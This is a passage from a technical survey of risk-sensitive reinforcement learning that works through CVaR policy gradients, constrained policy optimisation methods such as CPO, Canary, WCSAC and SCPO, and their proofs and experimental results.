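$$\hat g=\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1_{\{R_i\le\hat q\}}\,(R_i-\hat q)\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}).$$

Subtracting $\hat q$ resembles subtracting a baseline in an ordinary policy gradient, but here it is essential rather than optional, because a change in the policy also changes which episodes count as the worst. Greenberg and colleagues warn that if the baseline does not approach the true quantile, the estimate can stay wrong however much data it uses.

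If the robot that tosses a coin to choose its route has a collision on one of 400 trips, the tail at a risk level of 5% holds 20 trips: the collision and 19 trips by the long route. The quantile is 85, so the long trips contribute $85-85=0$. The collision contributes $-10{,}085/20\approx-504$ times 0.5, the derivative of the log-probability of crossing with respect to its log-odds, so the gradient is about −252. With a step size of 0.001, the probability of crossing falls from 50% to about 44%.

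The ordinary crossings don't contribute to the gradient, although in a standard policy gradient they would steer the robot towards the loading bay. But 82% of such batches contain no collision, so their gradient is zero.

The outcome depends on where training starts. If the robot crosses the bay on more than about 95.1% of trips, long trips and collisions together make up less than 5% of episodes, so the quantile rises to 100. A long trip, which returns 85, then counts among the worst episodes. Because no return exceeds 100, the CVaR gradient becomes exactly 20 times the gradient of the expected return $J$, which favours crossing the bay. If the robot starts by crossing on 99% of trips, exact gradient steps lead to Fast, with a CVaR of −102. They never reach Careful, with a CVaR of 85, because the policies in between are slightly worse than Fast.

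Sampling makes this harder to correct. When the robot nearly always crosses the bay, about 67% of batches of 400 trips contain no collision. Such a batch gives no gradient if every trip took the short route. Otherwise, it makes the robot even more likely to take the short route through the bay.

### Blindness to success

Even a batch full of successful episodes can give a gradient of zero. Greenberg and colleagues say a policy has a $\beta$-tail barrier if the worst fraction $\beta$ of its returns are all equal. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, every episode normally has either a return above the quantile, which excludes it from the sum, or a return equal to the quantile, which makes $R-\hat q$ zero. The policy cannot learn from its successes, a problem Greenberg and colleagues call blindness to success.

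They prove that the probability of escaping this state within $n$ updates is at most

$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}.$$

With a risk level of 5%, a barrier of 25% and batches of 400 episodes, the policy can escape only if a batch contains fewer than 20 episodes at the barrier, when the expected number is 100. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from its mean, the probability of such a batch is below $e^{-32}$. Otherwise, the gradient is zero, the policy stays the same and the next batch has the same odds. Over a million updates, the chance of escape is still below $10^{-7}$.

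Larger batches make the problem worse because the share of episodes at the barrier then varies less. But the theorem gives a useful bound only if the barrier is clearly wider than the tail. With a barrier of 6%, the bound for a single update is 92%.

Flat tails are common when returns take only a few values, for example when every failure earns the same score. The usual convergence proof for the CVaR gradient assumes that returns vary continuously, so it does not apply to flat tails.

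### The Guarded Maze

Greenberg and colleagues demonstrated the problem in their maze, where a guard sometimes charges a toll on the short path. Each step subtracts one point from the return, up to a total of 32, so an agent that meets no guard and never reaches the goal gets a return of −32. They trained each agent for 250 updates on batches of 400 episodes, with a risk level of 5%.

At first, about 70% of episodes reached the goal by the short path and 10% by the long one. With the CVaR gradient, the agent quickly learned to avoid the guard, and the share of long-path episodes rose as high as 50%, but none of these episodes were among the worst 5%. After about ten updates, the worst 20 episodes in most batches had all failed to reach the goal and had the same return of −32, so the gradient was zero.

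| Training method | Learned behaviour | Mean return | 5% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | Short path | 4 | −63 |
| CVaR gradient | Does not reach the goal | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | Long path | 2 | −7 |

Greenberg and colleagues' remedy is CeSoR (cross-entropy soft risk). It starts with a risk level of 100%, which gives the ordinary mean, and lowers it linearly to 5% over the first 80% of training, so successful episodes count at the start. On its own, this schedule taught the agent the short path, and by the time the risk level had fallen, the agent no longer tried the long one.

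CeSoR also makes difficult conditions more frequent during training. After each batch, it adjusts the guard's frequency and the average toll to resemble those in the lowest-return episodes. One episode in five still uses the original conditions, in case the difficult ones change as the agent learns. CeSoR corrects for the altered sampling with importance weights, which multiply each episode's contribution by the original probability of its conditions divided by their new probability. Oversampling without the gradual schedule did not reduce the agent's blindness, so CeSoR needed both parts.

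Greenberg and colleagues say that oversampling keeps the agent cautious while the risk level is still high. Exact importance weights would leave the expected gradient unchanged, so oversampling should not have this effect on average. But they limited the weights to between 0.2 and 5, which leaves the highest tolls with too much influence and probably accounts for some of the extra caution.

The method also worked on two less artificial tasks, both at a risk level of 1%. In a driving game, the agent's car followed another that drove erratically and made an emergency stop in about 4% of episodes. CeSoR reduced the average loss in the worst 1% of episodes by 28% compared with both other methods, and the plain CVaR gradient did worse on this measure than ordinary training. In the second task, an agent rented servers to handle requests, which surged suddenly in about one episode in 72. CeSoR cut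 the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes by 44% compared with ordinary training, but raised the average cost over all episodes by 7%. The plain CVaR gradient always kept eight servers running, while CeSoR normally ran five and added more during a surge.

CeSoR requires control over the training conditions, which an engineer may have in a simulator but often lacks elsewhere. Its convergence proof also assumes continuous returns, so it does not cover the flat tails that motivated the method.

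### Learning from the other episodes

Later methods try to use the whole batch without controlling the environment. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, start from the observation that an agent may need to be cautious only in some states. The warehouse robot has to choose carefully at the fork, but elsewhere it can drive as it would to maximise the mean. They therefore blend two policies:

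$$\pi(a\mid s)=w(s)\,\pi'(a\mid s)+\big(1-w(s)\big)\,\pi_n(a\mid s).$$

Here $\pi_n$ maximises the mean return, $\pi'$ can differ from it, and $w(s)$ sets the share of each policy in state $s$. All episodes can help train $\pi_n$, while the CVaR gradient trains $\pi'$ and $w$. Because $\pi_n$ leads the agent to some successes, the tail is less likely to be flat.

In a simpler version of the maze, the learned $w$ was high only near the start, where the safe path separates from the short one. The plain CVaR gradient did not learn a reasonable policy there, but the blend had an advantage because it was given the best average policy in advance. In tests with two simulated robots, a cheetah and a four-legged "ant", each robot stayed near its starting point when trained with the plain gradient and moved away from a region with noisy rewards when trained with the blend.

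Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, write CVaR as the average of the quantiles in the tail:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\frac1\alpha\int_0^\alpha\mathrm{VaR}_u(R)\,du.$$

An algorithm can optimise a quantile of the total return one step at a time, using every recorded step. Luo and Delage therefore combine the CVaR gradient with a gradient for quantiles of the return. The average of these quantiles equals CVaR, so the objective stays the same, but successful episodes now contribute to learning.

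They compared their method with the mixture policy and with return capping, which Mead and colleagues proposed in 2025. Return capping replaces each return $R$ by $\min(R,q^*)$, where $q^*$ is the quantile of the policy with the best CVaR, and maximises the ordinary average. In the warehouse that policy is Careful, so the cap is 85. The average capped return is 74.9 for Fast and 85 for Careful. The right cap is hard to find, because any value above about 95.1 gives Fast the higher average again.

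With only 20 episodes per batch, Luo and Delage's method quickly learned the safe path in the maze. Return capping earned high returns but did not settle on the safe path with every random seed, even with the correct cap. In a moon-landing game, a noisy bonus made one side of the landing area risky. Only the quantile method landed on the safe side almost every time, and it had the highest 20% CVaR. The mixture policy improved only slightly on the plain CVaR gradient there.

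Luo and Delage leave open whether the quantile updates always converge to the best policy. The evidence also comes from tasks with fairly visible risks. These tasks add large random rewards or penalties in a marked region, and the risk levels are 10% or 20%. A policy that avoids such a region could still miss a danger that appears once in 1,000 episodes.

### Extrapolating beyond the sample

At a risk level of 0.1%, the tail of a batch of 1,000 episodes contains a single episode. Extreme value theory can be used to estimate the tail from moderately bad outcomes. For many distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution with scale $\sigma$ and shape $\xi$. A larger $\xi$ means a heavier tail.

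Let $X=-R$ be the loss in an episode and $u$ the threshold, and let $s=\Pr(X>u)/\alpha$. If the fit is good and $\xi$ is below 1, the average loss in the worst fraction $\alpha$ is

$$u+\frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left[1+\frac{s^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\right].$$

Suppose that 5% of episodes lose more than 100 points and the scale is 10. At a risk level of 0.1%, $s$ is 50, and the formula gives an average loss that approaches 149 as the shape approaches 0, rising to 187 for a shape of 0.2 and 274 for a shape of 0.4. Over the same range of shapes, the average excess above the 100-point threshold rises only from 10 to 17 points, so a modest error in the fit can cause a large error in the estimated average loss far into the tail.

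Davar and colleagues (2025) used this approach to train policies. They estimated the gradient by changing one parameter at a time, which is too slow for a large neural network. In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) compute the whole gradient at once, which requires each simulated loss to change smoothly with the parameters.

They trained a network to offset the losses on an option by trading the underlying stock. The option paid out only if the stock rose from 100 to above 140 within 63 days, so large losses came mostly from rare jumps in the price. On 100,000 ordinary price paths, the network trained with the fitted tail and one trained on the empirical CVaR had the same mean error, −1.31, where positive errors are losses. On 3,000 paths with option payoffs in the top 0.1%, the fitted tail reduced the mean error from 17.49 to 10.03 and the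 largest error from 114.27 to 84.36.

Pérez Mendoza and Godin caution that these results do not show that overall tail risk fell by a similar amount. In a separate comparison over four runs, the fitted tail made early training faster and steadier, but both methods reached a similar CVaR after about 20 of the 50 training rounds. The results on the two sets of test paths are also hard to reconcile. The 100,000 ordinary paths should include about 100 from the top 0.1%, and with the empirical method about five of those should have errors above 49. Yet the largest error reported for that method on these paths is 50.09.

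Before using a fit, the algorithm tests whether the data are compatible with a generalised Pareto distribution. If no threshold passes, it uses the empirical CVaR, which still suffers from a shortage of data. Passing the test does not prove that the fit is right. The method estimates the shape parameter from the mean and variance of the excesses, using a formula that always gives a value below 0.5, so it underestimates the shape whenever the true value is 0.5 or higher.

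A more basic failure occurs when catastrophes have a different cause from ordinary bad outcomes. If the warehouse robot's delays varied from trip to trip, a tail fitted to them might predict how often it would be extremely late. But the delays would contain no information about how often it would hit a forklift or how severe the collision would be.

### Remembering the return so far

To maximise the mean, an agent can choose its actions based only on the current state. For CVaR, as for variance, it may also need to know how much reward it has already collected. Suppose the risk level is 50% and a coin toss pays 0 or 50 points. The agent then chooses between a certain 10 points and a gamble that pays 45 or −15 with equal probability.

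| Policy | Possible totals | 50% CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the 10 points | 10, 60 | 10 |
| Always gamble | −15, 35, 45, 95 | 10 |
| Gamble only after a toss that pays 0 | −15, 45, 60 | 15 |

After a toss that pays 0, both results of the gamble fall within the worst half of episodes, so only their average of 15 matters. After a toss that pays 50, losing the gamble would reduce the total to 35, which falls in the worst half, so the agent does better to take the certain 10. An agent that ignored the toss and gambled with some fixed probability could average at most 10 over its worst half of episodes.

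Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed in 2011 how to optimise CVaR by adding the running total of rewards to the state. For a fixed threshold $t$, the problem becomes an ordinary one whose only reward is $-(t-R)_+$ at the end of the episode, where $R$ is the episode's return. An outer search then finds the best $t$. Learning from one reward per episode is slow. Researchers also often leave out the running total for simplicity, and their best policy may then fall short of the best possible CVaR.

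### Risk over an episode and risk at each step

Static risk is the CVaR of the whole episode's return, calculated at the start. The plan that is best by this measure can differ from the one that is best when CVaR is recalculated later in the episode. In the coin-toss example, the best plan from the start is to gamble after receiving 0. But an agent that has just received 0 and considers only future rewards would take the certain 10, because the gamble's 50% CVaR is −15.

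Stepwise risk, which the literature calls dynamic risk, avoids this conflict by applying CVaR again at every step:

$$V(s)=\max_a\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[r+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

An algorithm can apply CVaR one step at a time without keeping a running total, but the result is not the average of the worst episodes. Suppose an episode is ten fair coin tosses that each pay 0 or 100 points. The expected total is 500, and the average total in the worst half of episodes is about 377. The stepwise 50% CVaR is 0 because it counts only the 0-point outcome of each toss, even though the chance of losing all ten is less than one in 1,000.

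*Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) minimises the CVaR of the cost in a single period once a system has reached steady operation. This suits an operator who worries about individual bad hours. However, this CVaR is the same whether those hours are spread over the year or consecutive, and consecutive bad hours may do far more damage.

In 2015 Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed a step-by-step method for static CVaR. In the reweighting formula, an opponent changes the probabilities of whole episodes. Their method divides this change into steps:

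$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\min_{\xi}\sum_{s'}P(s')\,\xi(s')\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\xi(s')}(R\mid s'),$$

where the weights $\xi(s')$ (unrelated to the Pareto shape) lie between 0 and $1/\alpha$ and average to 1. Each next state $s'$ receives its own risk level, $\alpha\xi(s')$, and the algorithm picks the best action for each state and risk level. Luo and colleagues note that Hau and colleagues found flaws in this method in 2023, with counterexamples in which it fails to optimise the policy.

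The problem appears even when the agent has only one choice to make. Suppose an agent enters room A or room B with equal probability. Room B always returns 30. In room A, the agent chooses between a certain 10 and a gamble that pays 100 or −20 with equal probability. At a risk level of 50%, the CVaR is 10 if the agent chooses the certain 10 and 5 if it chooses the gamble. The best possible CVaR is therefore 10, but the step-by-step method overestimates it as 16.7.

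To see why, let $z$ be the probability that the opponent assigns to room A. The certain choice is then worth $30-20z$, which is lowest at $z=1$. The gamble is worth $70z-30$ when $z$ is at least a half, and is lowest at $z=\tfrac12$. The step-by-step method lets the agent pick the better action for each $z$, so the opponent's best choice is $z=\tfrac23$, where both actions are worth 16.7. But the agent actually commits to a policy first, and the opponent can then pick the worst $z$ for that policy. The formula is still correct for evaluating a fixed policy.

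### Learning the whole distribution

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the full distribution of the return from each state and action, often as a set of quantiles. The random return $Z(s,a)$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$ has the same distribution as $r+\gamma Z(s',a')$, and training adjusts the estimates until the two distributions match.

This adds information but does not by itself change the objective, because the standard algorithms still choose the action with the highest mean. In the Guarded Maze, such an algorithm had a mean return of 3 and a 5% CVaR of −73, similar to ordinary policy gradients. Greenberg and colleagues also tested a version that chose the action with the best CVaR. Using this rule only after training gave a mean of −32 and a CVaR of −39. Using it during training as well gave −32 for both, the same as the CVaR gradient.

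Choosing the action with the best CVaR at each step is also the wrong rule for static risk. In the coin-toss example, it always takes the certain 10 and misses the policy with a CVaR of 15. In 2022, Lim and Malik gave counterexamples showing that the rule can converge to a policy that is optimal for neither static nor stepwise CVaR. Their own rule tracks the reward so far, and the best policy for static CVaR is stable under it if that policy exists and is unique. But Luo and colleagues point out that the new rule's behaviour from other starting points is generally unknown, and in their experiments both rules mostly performed poorly.

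## Limiting the probability of harmful outcomes

Maximising CVaR makes the worst episodes as good as possible on average, but it doesn't limit how bad they can be. Operators often require such a limit, for example that a battery must never run flat or that no more than one trip in 50 may cause serious damage. Methods that enforce limits measure harm with a cost signal separate from the reward. Some limit the average cost, some limit the probability of a high cost, and others limit the cost of each step.

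### Reward under a limit on cost

In a constrained Markov decision process, each step produces a cost $c_t$ as well as a reward. The total cost of an episode is $C(\tau)=\sum_t\gamma_c^tc_t$, where $\gamma_c$ is a discount factor for costs, and the problem is

$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[C(\tau)]\le\ell,$$

where $\ell$ is the cost limit. Eitan Altman set out the theory in a book of 1999. Linear programming solves small problems of this kind exactly if all the probabilities are known.

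The warehouse problem takes this form if we count damage as a separate cost instead of subtracting it from the reward. A trip that ends in a collision then has a return of 0 and a cost of 10,000, and all other trips have no cost. Fast has an expected return of 99.9 and an expected cost of 10, while Careful has an expected return of 85 and an expected cost of 0. If the limit on expected cost is 5, the best policy chooses each route with probability 1/2, which gives an expected return of 92.45 and an expected cost of 5.

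No fixed penalty would reliably lead to that policy. If each unit of cost subtracts $\lambda$ points from the reward, the short route is better by $14.9-10\lambda$ points. The optimiser therefore always crosses the loading bay when $\lambda$ is below 1.49 and never crosses when it is above that. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) found a similar sensitivity when they trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe area. With a penalty coefficient of 1 the robot incurred extremely high costs, and with a coefficient of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

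A common remedy is the Lagrangian, or primal-dual, method, which raises the penalty during training while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below. Its policies usually satisfy the constraint by the end of training, but they can violate it badly before then.

### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to respect the limit, at least approximately. Their method, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), applies the trust-region idea to reward and cost together. It predicts a new policy's cost from the old policy's data with the same kind of surrogate that TRPO uses for reward:

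$$L^C_k(\pi)=\mu(\pi_k)+\sum_s\rho_k(s)\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)A^C_k(s,a).$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the current policy, $\rho_k$ is its state-visitation distribution, and $A^C_k$ is its cost advantage, the extra future cost of an action compared with the policy's average action. Each update maximises the reward surrogate subject to $L^C_k(\pi)\le\ell$ and a limit $\delta$ on the average KL divergence.

The surrogate can be wrong, so the true cost may exceed the limit. Achiam and colleagues prove that the error is at most $2\gamma a_C/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the average total variation distance between the two policies, where $a_C$ is the largest expected cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state. (They use one discount factor, $\gamma$, for both signals.) A KL limit of $\delta$ keeps the average distance below $\sqrt{\delta/2}$, so

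$$\mu(\pi_{k+1})\le\ell+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,a_C.$$

Unlike TRPO's theorem, this result needs a limit only on the average divergence over visited states. The same argument gives a limit on how far the expected return can fall in one update.

This bound is also loose. At $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.01$ and $a_C=1$, it allows an overshoot of 1,400, although the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100 if each step costs between 0 and 1. Reducing the bound to 1 would require a KL limit of about 0.000000005.

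In practice CPO works much better than this. The program replaces the surrogates with linear approximations, then shortens any step that fails a check on the sampled data. If no step within the trust region satisfies the constraint, CPO takes a recovery step that ignores the reward and only lowers the cost. In most tasks, Achiam and colleagues also created a safety margin by adding the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost. Across simulated point masses, four-legged robots and a humanoid, CPO kept the average cost close to the limit, while the primal-dual method often overshot or overcorrected. In the point-mass tasks, CPO's average cost settled almost exactly on the limit.

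### A limit on an average

If a policy's average cost equals the limit and the costs of single episodes are spread symmetrically around it, half of all episodes exceed the limit. If the spread is uneven, episodes can exceed the limit less often but by far more. Fast meets an average-cost limit of 10 even though it wrecks something on one trip in 1,000, while a robot that scrapes a shelf on every trip, at a cost of 11, does not. Fast would still meet the limit if collisions became ten times as destructive and ten times as rare, because the harmless trips offset the ruinous one in the average, just as good returns offset bad ones in $J$.

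*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) gives this as the reason for moving from an expected-cost constraint to one on the tail. The direct way is a chance constraint,

$$\Pr\big(C(\tau)>\ell\big)\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted probability of a violation. Since the highest costs are the bad ones, this is the same as requiring the VaR of the cost at risk level $\varepsilon$ to be no higher than $\ell$.

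There are three main ways to train with such a constraint. An engineer can replace the cost of each episode by an indicator, which equals 1 if the total exceeded $\ell$ and 0 otherwise. The expected value of the indicator is the violation probability, so an algorithm for average costs, such as CPO, can limit it directly. Alternatively, she can require the CVaR of the cost, its average over the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of episodes, to stay below $\ell$. The remaining option is Cantelli's inequality, which uses only the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the cost and requires

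$$\mu+\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}-1}\le\ell.$$

At $\varepsilon=2\%$ the square root is exactly 7, so the mean has to lie at least seven standard deviations below the limit.

Any policy that meets the Cantelli constraint also meets the CVaR constraint, and any one that meets the CVaR constraint also meets the chance constraint. Fast shows that the reverse does not hold.

| Constraint at $\varepsilon=2\%$ | Lowest cost limit that Fast satisfies | Expected number of informative episodes in a batch of $N$ |
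|---|---|---|
| Indicator | 0 | $pN$ |
| CVaR | 500 | $\varepsilon N$ |
| Cantelli | about 2,220 | $fN$ |

Like any VaR constraint, the indicator does not measure how severe a violation is. The stricter constraints partly account for severity, but they also rule out some policies that satisfy the chance constraint.

### Noise at small permitted probabilities

The last column of the table comes from *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026), which analyses how well a batch of episodes can estimate each constraint. It measures noise by the relative variance, the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true value. The relevant probabilities are $p$, the policy's actual probability of exceeding the limit; $\varepsilon$, the permitted probability; and $f$, the probability that an episode has any cost.

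An indicator is zero unless the episode violates the limit, so only about $pN$ episodes in a batch of $N$ contribute to the estimate. CVaR uses the $\varepsilon N$ episodes in the tail. The mean and variance in Cantelli's inequality use every episode with a cost, about $fN$. Tangri and Calliess prove that, under their assumptions and up to a constant factor, the relative variance is $1/(pN)$ for the indicator, $1/(\varepsilon N)$ for CVaR and $1/(fN)$ for Cantelli. The results cover both the value of the constraint and its gradient.

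For the indicator the calculation is short. Suppose a policy violates the limit half as often as permitted, so that $p=\varepsilon/2$. The constraint's value is $p-\varepsilon=-p$, and the variance of the estimated violation probability is $p(1-p)/N$. Dividing by $p^2$ gives

$$\frac{1-p}{pN}.$$

With 1,000 episodes and $\varepsilon=2\%$, the typical error is about 31% of the true value. At $\varepsilon=0.02\%$, it is more than three times the true value, and nine in ten batches contain no violation. CVaR has a similar problem because its tail shrinks with $\varepsilon$. But a robot that uses energy on every step has $f=1$ whatever the permitted probability, so the noise in the Cantelli estimate remains of order $1/N$.

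When costs are so sparse that $f$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, the Cantelli constraint loses its advantage over CVaR, as Tangri and Calliess acknowledge. They also assume that, among episodes with a cost, the ratio of the average fourth power of the cost to the square of its average second power stays below a fixed constant. Rare catastrophes can make this ratio very large. If every ordinary trip by Fast cost 1 instead of 0, $f$ would be 1, but collisions would still account for nearly all of the average squared cost. The ratio would be about 1,000, and the relative variance of the estimated squared cost would be about $1{,}000/N$, the same as the indicator's for an event with a probability of one in 1,000. The Cantelli constraint is therefore much less noisy when harm builds up gradually and ordinary episodes carry information about bad ones, but it does not help detect a disaster that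 is absent from the batch.

### Canary

Tangri and Calliess build their algorithm, Canary, on CPO. They write the Cantelli constraint without a square root:

$$B(\pi)=\Big(\frac1\varepsilon-1\Big)\sigma^2(\pi)-\big(\ell-\mu(\pi)\big)^2\le0,\qquad\mu(\pi)\le\ell.$$

The condition on the mean is necessary because squaring removes the sign. Without this condition, a policy that always cost 1,000 would pass a limit of 100, because it would have no variance and a strongly negative $B$.

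CPO's surrogates need a quantity that is a sum of costs over steps, but the variance depends on $C(\tau)^2$, which is not such a sum. Canary gets round this by recording the cost so far, $y_t$, as part of the state. Without discounting, a new cost $c_t$ raises the square of the running total by

$$(y_t+c_t)^2-y_t^2=c_t^2+2y_tc_t,$$

and these increments add up to $C(\tau)^2$. For costs of 3 and then 4, they are 9 and 40, which sum to $7^2$. (With discounting, the state also includes the current discount, $\gamma_c^t$.) CPO's machinery can then predict the average squared cost in the same way as the average cost.

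Each update takes one of three forms, depending on what the trust region allows:

1. If some policy in the trust region is predicted to satisfy both conditions, Canary maximises the reward among such policies.
2. If the condition on the mean can be met but the Cantelli constraint can't, it ignores reward and lowers $B$ as far as possible while keeping the mean within its limit.
3. If even the condition on the mean is out of reach, it lowers the mean cost.

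For updates of the first form, Tangri and Calliess extend CPO's bound to

$$B(\pi_{k+1})\le K\left[\Big(\frac1\varepsilon-1\Big)\tilde a+2|\ell|\,a_C+\frac{2a_C}{\varepsilon}\Big(|\mu(\pi_k)|+\frac{a_C}{1-\gamma_c}\Big)\right],\qquad K=\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma_c}{(1-\gamma_c)^2},$$

where $\tilde a$ is the counterpart of $a_C$ for the squared cost. Take $\gamma_c=0.99$, $\delta=0.01$, a total cost between 0 and 100, a limit of 60 and a current mean of 50. Even if $a_C$ and $\tilde a$ are only 1, the bound is about 21 million, while $B$ cannot exceed 122,500. The bound grows without limit as $\gamma_c$ approaches 1. All the published tests use $\gamma_c=1$, so it has no force there. It also leaves out errors in the estimated advantages and costs, and Tangri and Calliess state plainly that no form of the update guarantees the chance constraint itself.

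### Tests at a 2% threshold

The evidence for Canary is therefore mainly experimental. Tangri and Calliess trained it on three tasks, allowing a 2% probability of exceeding each task's limit. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs forward, and its energy use counts towards a limit of 150. In PointGoal, a robot drives to a target past hazardous areas, with a limit of 100. In IcyLake, an agent crosses a small grid, and each visit to an icy tile adds 1 towards a limit of 5.5. They ran 30 random seeds per method and counted a seed as safe if at most 2% of its episodes in the second half of training exceeded the limit. The table gives the share of safe seeds, with the average reward in brackets.

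| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 100% (81) | 87% (4.0) | 87% (0.67) |
| CPO with an indicator | 0% (203) | 0% (12.1) | 7% (0.96) |
| CPO with a CVaR constraint | 0% (123) | 87% (6.4) | 53% (0.93) |
| PPO with a CVaR penalty | 3% (48) | 47% (7.3) | 0% (1.0) |
| PPO, unconstrained | 0% (1,321) | 0% (69.0) | 0% (1.0) |

Canary is the most reliable method on two tasks and ties with the CVaR version of CPO on PointGoal. The comparison looks fair in one important respect, because only the PPO version with a CVaR penalty had its settings chosen by a search.

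Canary gives up a lot of reward. On EcoAnt it earned 81, compared with 203 for CPO and 1,321 for unconstrained PPO. PPO exceeded the cost limit in 69% of episodes, so a safe policy could not have earned as much. CPO is a more informative comparison because it exceeded the limit in 3.0% of episodes, not far above the permitted 2%. Canary did so in only 0.2%, a tenth of the permitted rate, so it could probably have earned more reward and still satisfied the chance constraint. In a separate test on IcyLake, with a looser cost limit and various permitted probabilities, Canary's violation rate settled at between a quarter and a half of the permitted rate.

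The proof that connects the Cantelli constraint to the chance constraint does not explain the low violation rates on EcoAnt and PointGoal. In every seed on those tasks, $B$ was still positive on average over the second half of training, so Canary never settled at a point that satisfied the Cantelli constraint. The median policy's mean cost was 6.1 standard deviations below the limit on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal, less than the required seven. At those distances, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that violation rates stay below about 2.6% and 3.8%. The measured rates were lower, at 0.2% and 1.1%, because the inequality also holds for much worse distributions than the ones that occurred. On IcyLake, 22 of the 30 seeds satisfied the constraint.

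### Assuming a normal distribution

Designers can reduce this conservatism by assuming a shape for the distribution. Worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, assumes that costs follow a normal distribution. It extends soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns from stored experience and rewards a policy for randomness in its actions. As *GIN* (2022) explains, WCSAC estimates the mean and variance of the future cost for each state and action, then uses a closed-form formula to calculate the CVaR from them. It limits the CVaR with an adjustable penalty.

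At a risk level of 2%, the CVaR of a normal distribution lies 2.42 standard deviations above the mean, compared with seven in the Cantelli constraint. For Fast, the normal formula gives a CVaR of about 775, above the true value of 500. At a risk level of 0.1%, it gives about 1,070, when the true value is 10,000. So "worst-case" in the algorithm's name refers to an estimated tail average, and the estimate can be badly wrong in the far tail.

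Tangri and Calliess measured the same kind of failure in trained policies. Given the policies' means and standard deviations, a normal distribution predicts violation probabilities of around one in a billion on EcoAnt and one in 10 million on PointGoal. The actual rates were about two million and 30,000 times higher, respectively. They did not run WCSAC, so these results show only that the normal assumption understates risk.

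A later version of WCSAC drops the assumption and learns the distribution of costs with a network. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) points out that the size of the penalty still depends on the network's estimate of risk. If the network underestimates the tail early in training, the penalty stays too low and the agent violates the constraint. The paper proposes setting the penalty from the agent's actual performance, which avoids that error but still depends on bad episodes having occurred.

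*TRC* (2023) combines a CVaR constraint with a trust-region update. Comparisons between such methods need care, because many use mild risk levels. When *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning* compared its method with WCSAC, it set WCSAC's risk level to 90%. At that level, CVaR averages over nearly all episodes, so the constraint is close to an ordinary expected-cost constraint.

### Limits at every step

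All the constraints so far apply to the total cost of an episode, so a robot can make up for one dangerous moment by being careful the rest of the time. That is reasonable when the constraint is on energy use, but not when it is on the distance to a pedestrian. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) therefore limits the cost of each step to some value $w$.

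A separate constraint for every step would make the problem too expensive to solve. Their method, SCPO, limits the largest cost in the episode instead. It records the highest cost so far, $M_t$, as part of the state, and counts only increases:

$$D_t=\max(c_t-M_t,\,0).$$

For costs of 2, 1, 5 and 3, the running maximum increases by 2, 0, 3 and 0, and these increases sum to the overall maximum, 5. As with Canary's running total, an extra entry in the state allows the maximum to be written as a sum over steps, so trust-region surrogates can predict it.

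CPO requires only the predicted cost to be within the limit, so the actual cost may exceed it. SCPO also adds the surrogate's largest possible error to the prediction before comparing it with $w$, so an exact update guarantees that the expected maximum cost is at most $w$. This margin is $2(H+1)\,a_D\sqrt{\delta/2}$, where $H$ is the last step of the episode and $a_D$ is the largest expected advantage for the increases. With $H=1{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$, the margin is about 142 times $a_D$.

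In the experiments, Zhao and colleagues set the limit to zero. Since costs are never negative, only a policy that never incurs a cost can satisfy the exact condition. Until training finds such a policy, it can only take steps that reduce the cost. With these steps, SCPO brought the average cost close to zero on simulated robots ranging from a point mass to a four-legged walker, while CPO and other methods did not, even with their limits also set to zero. On a humanoid, SCPO had the lowest cost per step but a higher total cost than several other methods, because it took longer routes around the hazards.

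Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only in expectation, so violations remain possible after deployment. The original difficulty returns for any limit above zero. A trip by Fast contains at most one collision, so Fast's expected maximum cost equals its expected total cost of 10, and Fast still satisfies a limit of 10 on the expected maximum.

### From expectation to high probability

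The successor to SCPO addresses this by adding the variance. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, require

$$\mathbb{E}[D]+k\,\mathrm{Var}(D)\le w,$$

where $D$ is the largest cost in an episode. Their method, ASCPO, aims to keep at least a stated share of episodes within the limit, and calculates that share with APO's formula. Zhao and colleagues describe ASCPO as the first policy optimisation method to achieve such a guarantee without knowledge of the environment's dynamics, and report that it significantly outperformed existing methods on simulated robots.

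ASCPO therefore shares two of APO's weaknesses. First, its strictness depends on the unit of cost. With $k=7$, a limit of 1 and a cost of 2 per unsafe step, it accepts policies that are unsafe in up to 3.4% of episodes, but with a unit ten times as large, this rises to 24%. Second, the guaranteed share is zero if some policy can avoid all cost. Canary avoids both problems because the designer chooses the permitted probability directly, and this determines the multiple of the standard deviation.

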